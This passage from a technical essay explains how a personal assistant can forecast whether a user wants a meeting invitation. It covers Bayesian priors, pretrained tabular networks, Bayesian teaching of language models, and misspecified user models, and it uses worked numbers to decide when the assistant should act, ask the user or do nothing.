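A finite training run only approaches this optimum. Records that are rare under the prior contribute little to the loss, so training does little to correct the network's errors on them. Under Beta(6, 4), only 0.3% of users refuse ten invitations out of ten, so the network learns to forecast for such users from few examples.

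### Comparisons with exact inference

Gaussian processes allow a direct check of a network's forecasts, because their exact posterior has a formula. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. They left out the usual position information so that the order of the observations could not affect the forecast. Given two observed points, the network's predicted means and intervals were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match remained close with up to 2,000 observations and improved as the network trained on more datasets.

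If the length scale is also unknown, the forecast has no formula. The network came closer to the forecast than two standard approximations, one that fits the length scale as a point estimate and one that samples it by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Once trained, the network was over 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second. It averages over all the length scales in its prior, which would help with the user who has rated a single meeting.

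*Neural processes*, which Marta Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018, have a similar training loop. In the simplest version, one network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network makes predictions from the average of these lists. The model that learned from simulated menu searches was a neural process. Müller and colleagues generate their training data from an explicit prior, which lets them compare their network's output with the exact posterior. In their Gaussian process test, their network was clearly more accurate than a neural process with attention, a mechanism that weights observations by their relevance.

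A service could also run the loop on real records, by hiding each user's sixth answer and predicting it from the first five. The optimal prediction is then the acceptance rate among all users with the same record, which is also the best available probability for any one of them. With 10,000 users, enough would share the record of five acceptances to estimate that rate to within about 0.01. But once the records include senders, hours and topics, hardly any two users have the same record, so the network must generalise between similar ones. It can then overfit the set of users, just as an ordinary network overfits a set of examples.

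If a service's user population is still unknown, the simulation can include that uncertainty too, by first drawing a population and then drawing users from it. *Universal priors* (2026) tests this idea on a problem with a small number of candidate populations, where the exact hierarchical Bayesian answer is easy to compute. The pretrained transformer's estimates were very close to that answer.

### The posterior behind the forecast

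A prior-data fitted network gives almost the same forecast for the user with five acceptances and the user with 365 out of 500, although only the first user's rate is still in doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) points out that these networks don't quantify the uncertainty in quantities such as a predicted mean.

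The information is contained only in how the forecast would change after further answers. A *martingale posterior* recovers it by simulating those answers. The software draws a sixth answer at random from the network's forecast, adds it to the record, draws a seventh from the new forecast, and continues for hundreds of answers. The final acceptance frequency is one plausible value of the user's true rate, and repeating the simulation gives a distribution of such values. For the user with five acceptances, exact forecasts would produce the Beta(11, 4) posterior.

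Nagler and Rügamer build a sampling procedure on this idea and prove that it converges. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to TabPFN, the best-known network of this type, and reports that the resulting intervals have close to the intended coverage.

### TabPFN on small tables

TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, some generated by random Bayesian neural networks and others by structural causal models, which compute each column from earlier ones by simulated cause and effect. According to Prior Labs' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 features, and the newest handles a million rows and 6,000 features. TabPFN-3.5 models came first on all seven benchmarks in the report, including one that scores predicted distributions of numerical outcomes with proper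 scoring rules.

An independent study of calibration had less favourable results. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks he knew, so he could compare each forecast with the true probability instead of a noisy outcome. He tested TabPFN-3.5 and two similar networks, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, against a penalised logistic regression designed for rare events. The main experiment had 48 scenarios, each with 200 to 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, 10% or 30%. By his main measure, the average distance between forecast and true risk, TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to the regression in 44 scenarios and better in four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events.

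With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the regression had median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, so its forecasts were much too extreme. TabICLv2 had slopes of 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 across the scenarios with 200 or 500 patients. With 200 patients and the 10% event rate, the differences varied too much between samples to pass Ebrahim's preregistered test. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, each pretrained network beat the regression by a clear margin in 25% to 38% of cases and lost by that margin in none. The wins came mostly from small samples with many predictors, the conditions closest to those of a personal assistant.

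A single setting can worsen the calibration of even a network trained to imitate Bayesian inference. TabICLv2 divides its logits by a fixed temperature of 0.9, which makes every forecast more extreme. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, only 8% to 13% of its samples met Ebrahim's basic standard of calibration. Changing the temperature to 1 raised this to between 62% and 71%. Recalibrating on too little data did harm, as in earlier experiments. In one scenario with 500 patients, fitting a correction to another 100 raised TabPFN-3.5's average error from 0.015 to 0.035.

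Other comparisons are broadly favourable. *TabReliBench* (2026) ranks models by how far the coverage of their 80% prediction intervals is from 80% on 81 datasets with numerical outcomes. TabPFN-3.5 had an average rank of 4.5, behind TabICLv2 at 4.0 and the leader, Causilo, at 3.4. BART, a Bayesian model made of decision trees, ranked 7.4, and an ordinary neural network called RealMLP ranked 8.1.

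Invitations are mostly text, so an assistant would first have to convert them into numbers. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) does this with fixed pretrained networks and passes their outputs to TabPFN, typically with 100 examples per class. TabPFN had the best average rank on both log loss and expected calibration error. Temperature scaling reduced the competing methods' calibration error to TabPFN's level, but their log loss remained higher. Giving TabPFN all the numbers the pretrained networks produced, instead of only 96, made its calibration worse.

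Ebrahim's simulated tables all have at least 150 rows, while a five-answer record has only five. TabPFN's prior also describes tables in general and contains nothing about how often people accept meetings. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a systematic difference between the artificial tables used for pretraining and the process that generates the real data can damage both calibration and accuracy. With only five rows, the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior, so a network trained on data from simulated or real users of the same service would be a safer choice.

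### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models can also adapt to examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The proof for prior-data fitted networks suggests why. Pretraining minimises log loss on the next word over a vast range of documents, each with its own topic, author and purpose. If z stands for these hidden properties, the best forecast of the next word is

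p(next word | text so far) = ∫ p(next word | z, text so far) p(z | text so far) dz.

This is a posterior predictive distribution, with the variety of documents as the prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues on this basis that in-context learning follows from optimal prediction across tasks. It cites evidence that the procedures small transformers learn for such problems approach Bayesian estimators as the networks grow. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models predicting biased coin flips updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule, and that their errors came mainly from poor priors.

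The evidence against this comes from tests of properties that any Bayesian forecaster must have. One is that the current forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the possible next forecasts. After five acceptances, the exact forecast is 0.733. It becomes 0.750 if the user accepts the sixth invitation and 0.688 if the user refuses, so the average is 0.733 × 0.750 + 0.267 × 0.688 = 0.733. If a forecaster violates this, its own probabilities imply, before any new evidence arrives, which way its forecast will move on average. Another property is that the order of exchangeable examples doesn't affect the forecast. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that real language models pass such tests only in part, and that the order of examples does affect their predictions.

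Both sets of findings can be true, because the derivation describes the optimum for text that resembles the training data, and a list of one new user's choices may not resemble that data much. For personalisation, the more useful test is whether a language model's predictions about a user improve over the conversation.

### Five rounds of flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues ran that test with simulated travellers in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals the right choice. Each user gives every feature a fixed weight from −1 to 1 and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers also tested the model on 100 new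 sets of flights without giving it the answers.

With so few possible users, exact Bayesian inference is easy. The researchers' *Bayesian assistant* starts with equal probability on all 624, updates after every choice according to which users would have made it, and recommends the best flight given what remains. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The other accuracies were:

| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
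|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The people, who took the assistant's role for 48 of the simulated users, improved more than most of the language models but still did far worse than the exact calculation. Neither extending the conversation to 30 rounds nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Gemma 2. In their summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

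Part of the problem was how the models used the information. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5 and computed the recommendation from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. It rose from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not improve for a small Qwen model.

The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 simulated conversations. In one version, the conversations contained the right answer in every round. In the other, which they call *Bayesian teaching*, they contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its many early mistakes. They also tested the tuned models on choosing hotels and on shopping for real products from an online store, with no further training. The accuracies after five rounds were:

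| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Right answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Right answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
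| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better in all nine comparisons. The shopping result matters most for practice, because a Bayesian model of what shoppers want is hard to write down. Training directly on shopping conversations still gave higher accuracy, between 81% and 84%.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to choose flights. All the models, including the Bayesian assistant, predicted these people's choices less accurately than those of simulated users, because people often contradicted the preferences they had stated. The untuned models predicted well at first, since most people like cheap flights, but did not improve from round to round. The tuned models improved, and those trained on Bayesian guesses again beat those trained on correct answers. They also beat the Bayesian assistant, which assumes that users never choose inconsistently.

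### Why can guesses teach better than answers?

This result seems to conflict with the theory of prior-data fitted networks, which learn the Bayesian forecast from true answers. True answers should be enough with unlimited simulated users, but each one is a single random draw. Estimating the acceptance rate after five acceptances with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 80 users with that record, whereas a Bayesian teacher has already averaged over all possible users and can give that rate in one example.

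In the first round of the flight task, the right answer depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed. No rule could predict it reliably, so training on right answers produces weight updates that partly cancel out. But the Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the flights and the choices so far, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more conversations. They did rule out two simpler explanations. One was that mistakes merely prevent overfitting. Random mistakes should then help too, but a model trained on right answers with 40% random errors reached only 45% accuracy. The other was that the result depended on the assistant's prior, which matched the simulated users exactly. When the researchers replaced it with a prior opposed to the language model's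 own, the resulting model still reached 66%.

Bayesian teaching can make the student overconfident, because the teacher passes on only its top choice and not its probabilities. After five acceptances, such a teacher would always recommend accepting, and the student would minimise its log loss by giving "accept" a probability of 100%. An engineer who wants calibrated forecasts should train on the teacher's full probabilities, or on true answers from a very large number of users.

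### What the tuned models encode

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same models more closely, mainly Gemma 2. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses made the same choice as the assistant 84% of the time. The model trained on right answers did so 69% of the time, and the untuned model about a third of the time, which is the chance level. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either tuned model, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the sensitivity to order that ordinary language models show.

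The researchers also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the three flights. This spread correlated with the assistant's at 0.61 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.30 for the model trained on right answers. The first model therefore tended to be more uncertain when the assistant was, even though its training data contained no probabilities. One likely reason is that the assistant's top choice is harder to predict when two flights are nearly tied.

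Both tuned models were still more decisive than the assistant, as we would expect from training on single choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to multiply the assistant's expected utilities by four before converting them into probabilities to make the comparison fair. The comparison does not measure calibration, because those probabilities represent how much better one flight is than another, not how likely the user is to choose it. Qiu and colleagues reported accuracy, which does not measure calibration either.

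Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models represent the user's preferences internally. They trained linear predictors to predict the assistant's beliefs from the networks' internal activity, then calculated recommendations from these decoded beliefs. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 0.02, to 0.86, for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, and by 0.09, to 0.78, for the model trained on right answers. The model trained on right answers had therefore encoded information about the user that it did not fully use.

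Changing the encoded beliefs also changed the first model's recommendations. When the researchers inserted a new preference into its middle layers, its decision to switch or keep its recommendation matched Bayes' rule with an accuracy of 0.77. The model trained on right answers scored 0.52, close to chance. The intervention worked only when it covered many positions and several layers at once, so the belief is not stored in a single place that an engineer could read or edit.

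The fine-tuned models all date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 improved from 45% to 58% over five rounds without special training, so larger models may need less of it. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* compares a more recent model with people, but general skill with probabilities does not guarantee that a model will learn one person's tastes. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would benefit larger models or those trained to reason at length. A test of this for personal assistants should also compare the probability the model gives each option with how often users choose it.

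## What happens when the model's assumptions about the user are wrong?

In the flight experiment, the exact Bayesian assistant's prior matched the simulated travellers perfectly, and the travellers always chose in the way its likelihood assumed. No real service has either advantage, and the guarantees of Bayesian inference depend on both.

### What Bayes' rule guarantees

Suppose that each user's acceptance rate θ really is a draw from the prior, and that the answers really follow the likelihood. The forecasts are then calibrated on average over users. To prove this, write D for a user's record, Y for the next answer and p(D) for the forecast. Bayes' rule makes p(D) equal to P(Y = 1 | D), the true frequency of acceptance among all users with that record. Several records may lead to the same forecast p, and averaging over them gives

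P(Y = 1 | p(D) = p) = E[P(Y = 1 | D) | p(D) = p] = p,

which is the definition of calibration.

A similar argument applies to intervals for θ, as Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. Drawing a rate from the prior and then a record from the likelihood gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the record first and then a rate from its posterior. Each user's true rate therefore behaves like a random draw from that user's posterior, and 90% of users have a rate inside their 90% interval. This coverage also depends on computing the posterior accurately. In a standard hierarchical model of results from eight schools, Cai and colleagues had to widen the intervals from a fast variational approximation by a factor of about 2.5.

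Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities are consistent with one another, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, whatever evidence they have to the contrary. Dawid considered this a problem for the theory. The forecasts will in fact be calibrated if the model includes the true process and the prior rules out none of the model's parameter values.

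An assistant that accepts meetings without learning whether the user wanted them gets no feedback on its predictions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if it treats them as independent. If the assistant has seen five acceptances and gives each of the next 100 invitations a 0.73 probability of being wanted, its own posterior implies that the fraction actually wanted will vary around 0.73 with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

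If the prior is wrong, p(D) is no longer the true frequency among users with record D. For example, if rates follow the more spread-out Beta(1.2, 0.8), 89% of users with five acceptances will accept a sixth invitation, but a model with a Beta(6, 4) prior forecasts 73%. If the likelihood is wrong, even a correct prior doesn't fix the forecast. For example, the five acceptances may have been a single decision about a weekly series of meetings. They should then count as one acceptance, and the right forecast for an unrelated invitation under the Beta(6, 4) prior is 7/11, or 64%.

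### A user who wants one invitation in ten

Under Beta(6, 4), only about one user in 16,000 has an acceptance rate of 0.1 or less. Such a user gets these forecasts from the original prior and from a weaker one with the same mean, with a typical user's record for comparison:

| Record | Forecast under Beta(6, 4) | Forecast under Beta(1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptances in five | 0.40 | 0.17 |
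| Two acceptances in 20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Five acceptances in five | 0.73 | 0.89 |

If the user's recorded answers match their true rate of 0.1, the forecast comes within 0.05 of that rate after 90 answers under the original prior and after 18 under the weaker one.

The intervals are worse, because no possible record of five answers produces a 90% interval for θ that contains this user's true rate. Under the Beta(6, 4) prior, the lowest such interval comes from five refusals and runs from 0.21 to 0.61. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only when averaged over the prior, "not for any single parameter value".

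One possible fix is to recalibrate the model on simulated users who resemble this one, with rates drawn from the user's own posterior. Cai and colleagues tested this in a simple Gaussian model, where the exact posterior for an observation y has a mean of y/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Recalibration moved the mean to 3y/4, which halved the pull towards the prior, but it also made the posterior overconfident by cutting the standard deviation to 0.61.

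The weaker prior can also lead to poor forecasts. It implies that 23% of users accept either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of invitations. If the population follows Beta(6, 4), a forecast of 0.89 after five acceptances is too high by 0.16. For that population, the average squared error of the weaker prior's forecasts after five answers is 0.024, slightly more than the 0.022 from ignoring each user's record.

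### Priors that allow for unusual people

A *mixture prior* avoids much of this problem. Suppose 95% of users follow Beta(6, 4) and 5% follow Beta(1, 9), a group that accepts one invitation in ten on average. After five refusals in a row, the probability that the user belongs to the second group rises from 5% to 55%, and the forecast is 0.22. After two acceptances in 20 invitations, the forecast is 0.14, but after five acceptances in a row it is still 0.73. If the second group doesn't exist, the forecasts get worse mainly for ordinary users who happen to refuse several invitations in a row. A mixture helps only with the kinds of unusual user that the engineer included.

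*Heavy-tailed* priors make extreme values rare but not nearly impossible, so the pull towards the average weakens for users who are far from it. Suppose a user's first rating is five points above average and the rating noise has a variance of 1. A Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 gives an estimate of 2.5 points above average. A heavy-tailed Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives about 4.6.

A third approach keeps the usual estimate and widens its interval. For a user with almost no data, a Gaussian population model gives a 95% interval that extends 1.96 population standard deviations on either side of the average. If the population has a different shape, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of users can fall outside that interval, by Chebyshev's inequality. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that coverage can therefore fall to 74%, and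 that the possible shortfall increases with the amount of shrinkage. Their robust intervals keep average coverage at 95% for any shape of population, using only estimates of features such as its variance. When the population is Gaussian, they are only slightly longer than the usual intervals. But the guarantee is an average over users, and the person who wants one invitation in ten may be among the 5% whose intervals miss the true value.

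Some evidence also suggests that the shape often matters little. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, modelled high blood pressure in a trial that enrolled 2,763 women and followed them for five annual visits. They tried four very different distributions for the differences between women, including one with only three possible values, and the estimated effects of body mass and medication hardly changed. However, those effects are common to all the women, whereas an assistant needs each person's own parameter, which depends much more directly on the prior when the record is short.

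### Choices that do not reflect wishes

The model learns from what the user clicks, but the assistant needs to forecast what the user wants. Suppose someone wants 30% of the meetings he is invited to, but is so rushed that he accepts half of his invitations without reading them. He then accepts 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. After 500 answers, a model that assumes he wants every meeting he accepts estimates that he wants about 65% of them, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its forecasts of his clicks are calibrated, but more than half of the meetings he accepts are ones he doesn't want. More answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Accepting invitations out of habit can have the same effect.

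A model can also overestimate how consistently people choose. Suppose a user is initially thought equally likely to favour short or long meetings, then twice chooses the shorter of two. If people follow their taste 95% of the time, the probability that this user favours short meetings is 0.997, but if they follow it only 70% of the time, the probability is 0.84. The simulated users in Shen and colleagues' merging experiments were unusually consistent by design. A language model judged each pair of outputs in both orders, and the researchers discarded ties and any choice that changed with the order. People in a hurry would make many choices like the ones discarded.

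Researchers have studied such errors mainly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour. Models usually assume that people mostly take the better action and deviate from it at random. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour harmed inference far more when the model wrongly made this assumption than when it described the behaviour correctly. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. A model that assumes normal foresight infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

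How much damage does a slightly wrong model of choice do? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results that point in opposite directions. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a human whose behaviour is almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the observed actions, which is an unlikely coincidence. The favourable result assumes that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward grows can't become more attractive again as it grows further. Then

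expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour,

where c measures how strong the concavity is. A better model of choice therefore gives a tighter bound on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the inferred landing position fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the method produced point estimates, so the experiment did not test whether a posterior would have been calibrated.

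One remedy is to infer people's errors together with their wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people abandon when a temptation is near. But this can't solve the problem of the rushed user, because the same 65% acceptance rate fits someone who wants 30% of invitations and accepts half without reading them, someone who wants 50% and accepts 30% without reading them, and someone who reads everything and wants 65%. Only other evidence, such as later cancellations or the answer to a direct question, can distinguish them.

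### Tastes that change

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume that people's behaviour stays fixed. Suppose a user accepts 80 of her first 100 invitations, then changes jobs and accepts only four of the next 20. Under the Beta(6, 4) prior, the forecast for her next invitation is still 0.69, with a standard deviation for θ of 0.04, although her current rate is about 0.2.

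The usual remedy is to discount old data. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, while the prior keeps its full weight, the forecast after the same 120 answers falls to 0.48. But this also limits a user's whole record to the weight of at most 20 answers, so the prior always keeps at least a third of the total weight, even for users who don't change. Ana, who accepts 90% of her invitations, would get a forecast of about 0.80 even after thousands of answers. Slower discounting would reduce this error, but the forecast would take longer to adjust after a user changes jobs.

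### Narrow posteriors around wrong answers

A model may also leave out something the user cares about. Suppose half of a user's invitations include an agenda, and the user accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A model with a single acceptance rate will estimate it at about 0.5. After 500 answers, the standard deviation of that estimate is about 0.02, but the forecast for each invitation is still 0.4 away from the true probability. The forecasts are at least right on average, but if a new colleague starts including an agenda with every invitation, they will be too low on average as well.

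When no parameter value describes the true process, the posterior usually concentrates on the values whose predictions are closest to that process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this even for models with infinitely many parameters. A narrow posterior therefore means that it has settled near the best parameter values the model allows, which may still predict poorly.

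When a model's assumptions are wrong, its best fit may even reverse a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which people usually prefer c to b, b to d, and d to c. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, so it can't represent this cycle. Even with unlimited data, its scores favour c and d on average, while the average log-odds of the true preferences favour a and b. The example is contrived, and the reversal depends on one pair with a lopsided preference. Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds slightly favours c and d, as the model does.

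Sometimes the estimate is right but its stated uncertainty is wrong. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) explains why. With n answers and one parameter, the posterior variance approaches 1/(nV), where V is the average curvature of the log likelihood per answer. The real variance of the estimate is Λ/(nV²), where Λ is the variance of the log likelihood's slope under the true process. The two variances are equal if the model is right. If invitations come in weekly series of five and the user makes one decision for each whole series, Λ is five times V. The 90% interval then contains the true rate only 54% of the time, however long the record becomes. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that when a hierarchical model wrongly assumes Gaussian data, its estimates can approach the truth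 at the best possible speed while its intervals remain invalid.

A *tempered likelihood* corrects the spread by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 1/5, each answer counts as a fifth of an answer, which is exactly the right weight for the weekly series. A cold posterior does the opposite and counts the data more than once.

Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing η from data. The one with the most reliable coverage repeatedly resamples the record and adjusts η until the intervals contain the original estimate at the intended rate. In some of their examples, the model was too wrong for any method to work. Resampling, like cross-validation, doesn't help when all five answers are the same. Tempering also can't correct an estimate centred on the wrong value, such as the rushed user's 0.65.

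### Which errors can the data reveal?

Some assumptions can be tested on a single user with a long enough record. Dawid points out that an ordinary calibration check is a poor test of a model with a constant acceptance rate, because the model's forecasts settle at the user's long-run frequency even if the answers depend on one another. He suggests checking only the answers that follow an acceptance. For a user who accepts half of all weekly series, 90% of the answers that follow an acceptance are also acceptances, which should become apparent within a few dozen invitations.

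Asking a user about the same pair of options twice tests consistency. If the user doesn't remember the earlier answer, the two answers should agree about 90% of the time for someone who follows their taste 95% of the time, but only 58% of the time for someone who follows it 70% of the time. Comparing early answers with recent ones can reveal a change in taste, but with 20 answers in each group the standard error is about 0.15, so only large changes are detectable. None of these checks is useful with five answers.

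A service can test the shape of the prior only by looking across many users. A *predictive check* simulates records from the model and compares them with the real ones. Under Beta(6, 4), about 280 of 10,000 users would be expected to refuse all of their first five invitations. If 5% of users belong to the group that wants one invitation in ten, about 590 will. That difference is large enough to show that the group exists, but not which of the 590 belong to it. The service can also use many users' records to choose the discount rate and η by finding the values that best predict each person's next answer.

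Even a large collection of records can mislead if people with certain tastes leave early. The number of observations for each person is then linked to that person's parameter, and McCulloch and Neuhaus treat ignoring this link as another way of getting the population distribution wrong. Hämäläinen and colleagues consider misspecification "very likely in user models" and recommend retraining on real behaviour as it becomes available.

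Simulating data from the model itself tests only the computation. *Bayesian Workflow* also recommends simulating data under assumptions that differ from the model's, to find out how bad the inferences would be. The 54% coverage for weekly series comes from a simulation of this kind. It shows how well the intervals hold up when the model's assumption is wrong, but not whether real users behave like the simulated ones.

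### Does the prior just take over the network's overconfidence?

A probabilistic model may only move the overconfidence from the network into the prior. After five answers, the Beta(6, 4) prior still supplies two thirds of the weight in the forecast. For the user who wants one invitation in ten, maximum likelihood does better after five refusals, since its forecast of 0 is closer to the true rate of 0.10 than the probabilistic model's 0.40. Oakes (1985) proved that no prior can guarantee calibration whatever happens, so "self-calibrating priors" in Dawid's sense do not exist. Giving the prior a prior of its own doesn't solve the problem, because the second prior can also be wrong.

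The objection is correct about the intervals, because a prior that is too narrow makes the model overconfident about the user's rate, as in Shen and colleagues' test of an overly concentrated prior. But the model's forecasts are then usually too moderate, unlike those of an overtrained network. A prior that is too wide, such as Beta(1.2, 0.8) for a population that follows Beta(6, 4), makes them too extreme.

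More importantly, a population prior describes users in general, so developers can test it against thousands of short records, but five answers from one person are too few to test a network's near-certainty about them. A new service has no such records, so its prior is an engineer's guess and the sceptic's objection applies in full. The objection also applies to the assumed link between what users click and what they want, but an ordinary network trained on the same clicks would make the same mistake.

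## When should a system act, ask or leave the decision to the user?

A forecast affects the user only through what the assistant does with it. The assistant can accept an invitation on its own, ask the user first, or let the invitation lapse. Suppose that accepting a wanted meeting is worth 1, accepting an unwanted one is worth −4, letting the invitation lapse is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.2 because it interrupts the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the meeting, accepting has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. Asking has an expected value of p − 0.2, because the assistant then accepts only if the user says yes.

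| Probability p | Do nothing | Ask | Accept | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 | Ask |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.33 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.95 | Accept |

Accepting beats asking only when p is above 0.95, and asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.2. The forecast for the user with five acceptances is 0.73 (the table row uses the exact value, 11/15), so the system should ask. If an overtrained network gives the sixth invitation a probability of 0.99, the system will accept it, with a calculated expected value of 0.95. If the true probability is 0.73, the expected value of accepting is −0.33, which is 0.87 worse than asking.

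Overconfidence does no harm here unless it pushes the forecast over a threshold. If the network gave a forecast of 0.90 instead of 0.73, the system would still ask the user. But one user's record is usually too short to check calibration near 0.95, the threshold that matters most.

A calibrated assistant asks a lot of questions. Under the Beta(6, 4) prior, a new user has to accept 71 invitations in a row before the forecast exceeds 0.95, compared with 15 under the weaker Beta(1.2, 0.8) prior. A model that also uses the sender and the hour could stop asking about some kinds of meeting much sooner, but a cautious assistant would still interrupt the user often in the first weeks.

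### What is an answer worth?

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. If the user always answers correctly, the assistant gets p on average by asking, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Without asking, it gets the larger of 0 and 5p − 4 on average. The value of the information is therefore p when p is at most 0.8, and 4(1 − p) when p is higher.

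An answer is thus worth 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.8 at p = 0.8 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. It is worth most at p = 0.8, where the assistant is indifferent between accepting and doing nothing, rather than at p = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. If the penalty for asking is more than 0.8, the assistant should never ask about a single invitation.

### When does the kind of uncertainty matter?

For one isolated decision, only the probability p matters, not where it came from. This holds even when the assistant can ask, because the user's reply settles that decision wherever p came from.

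The reply can also improve later decisions, but only if the uncertainty is reducible. After five acceptances, one more answer moves the forecast from 0.73 to either 0.75 or 0.69, but it barely moves the forecast for the user with 500 answers. Information has value only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does. The assistant would ask at both 0.75 and 0.69, so even the larger change doesn't help with the next decision.

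The difference is clearer with the user who had accepted morning meetings with her manager and refused afternoon meetings with clients. Her manager now proposes an afternoon meeting, and the forecast probability that she will accept is 0.5. Suppose she accepts 99% of such meetings if she decides by sender, and 1% if she decides by hour. Suppose also that she is busy, so the harm from interrupting her with a question is 0.6. For this meeting alone, asking has a net value of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it is better to do nothing.

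The question becomes worthwhile if her manager will propose a second afternoon meeting. If she says yes, the forecast for the second meeting is 0.98, and accepting it without asking again is worth 0.90. If she says no, the assistant lets the second meeting lapse. The answer therefore adds 0.45 on average to the second decision, more than the 0.1 lost on the first. For a user whose long record shows that she accepts half of these meetings unpredictably, the forecast would stay at 0.5 and asking would never be worthwhile. An approximation that hides reducible uncertainty, as the mean-field method did in the same example, would lead the assistant to treat these two users alike.

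### Chow, Maes and Horvitz

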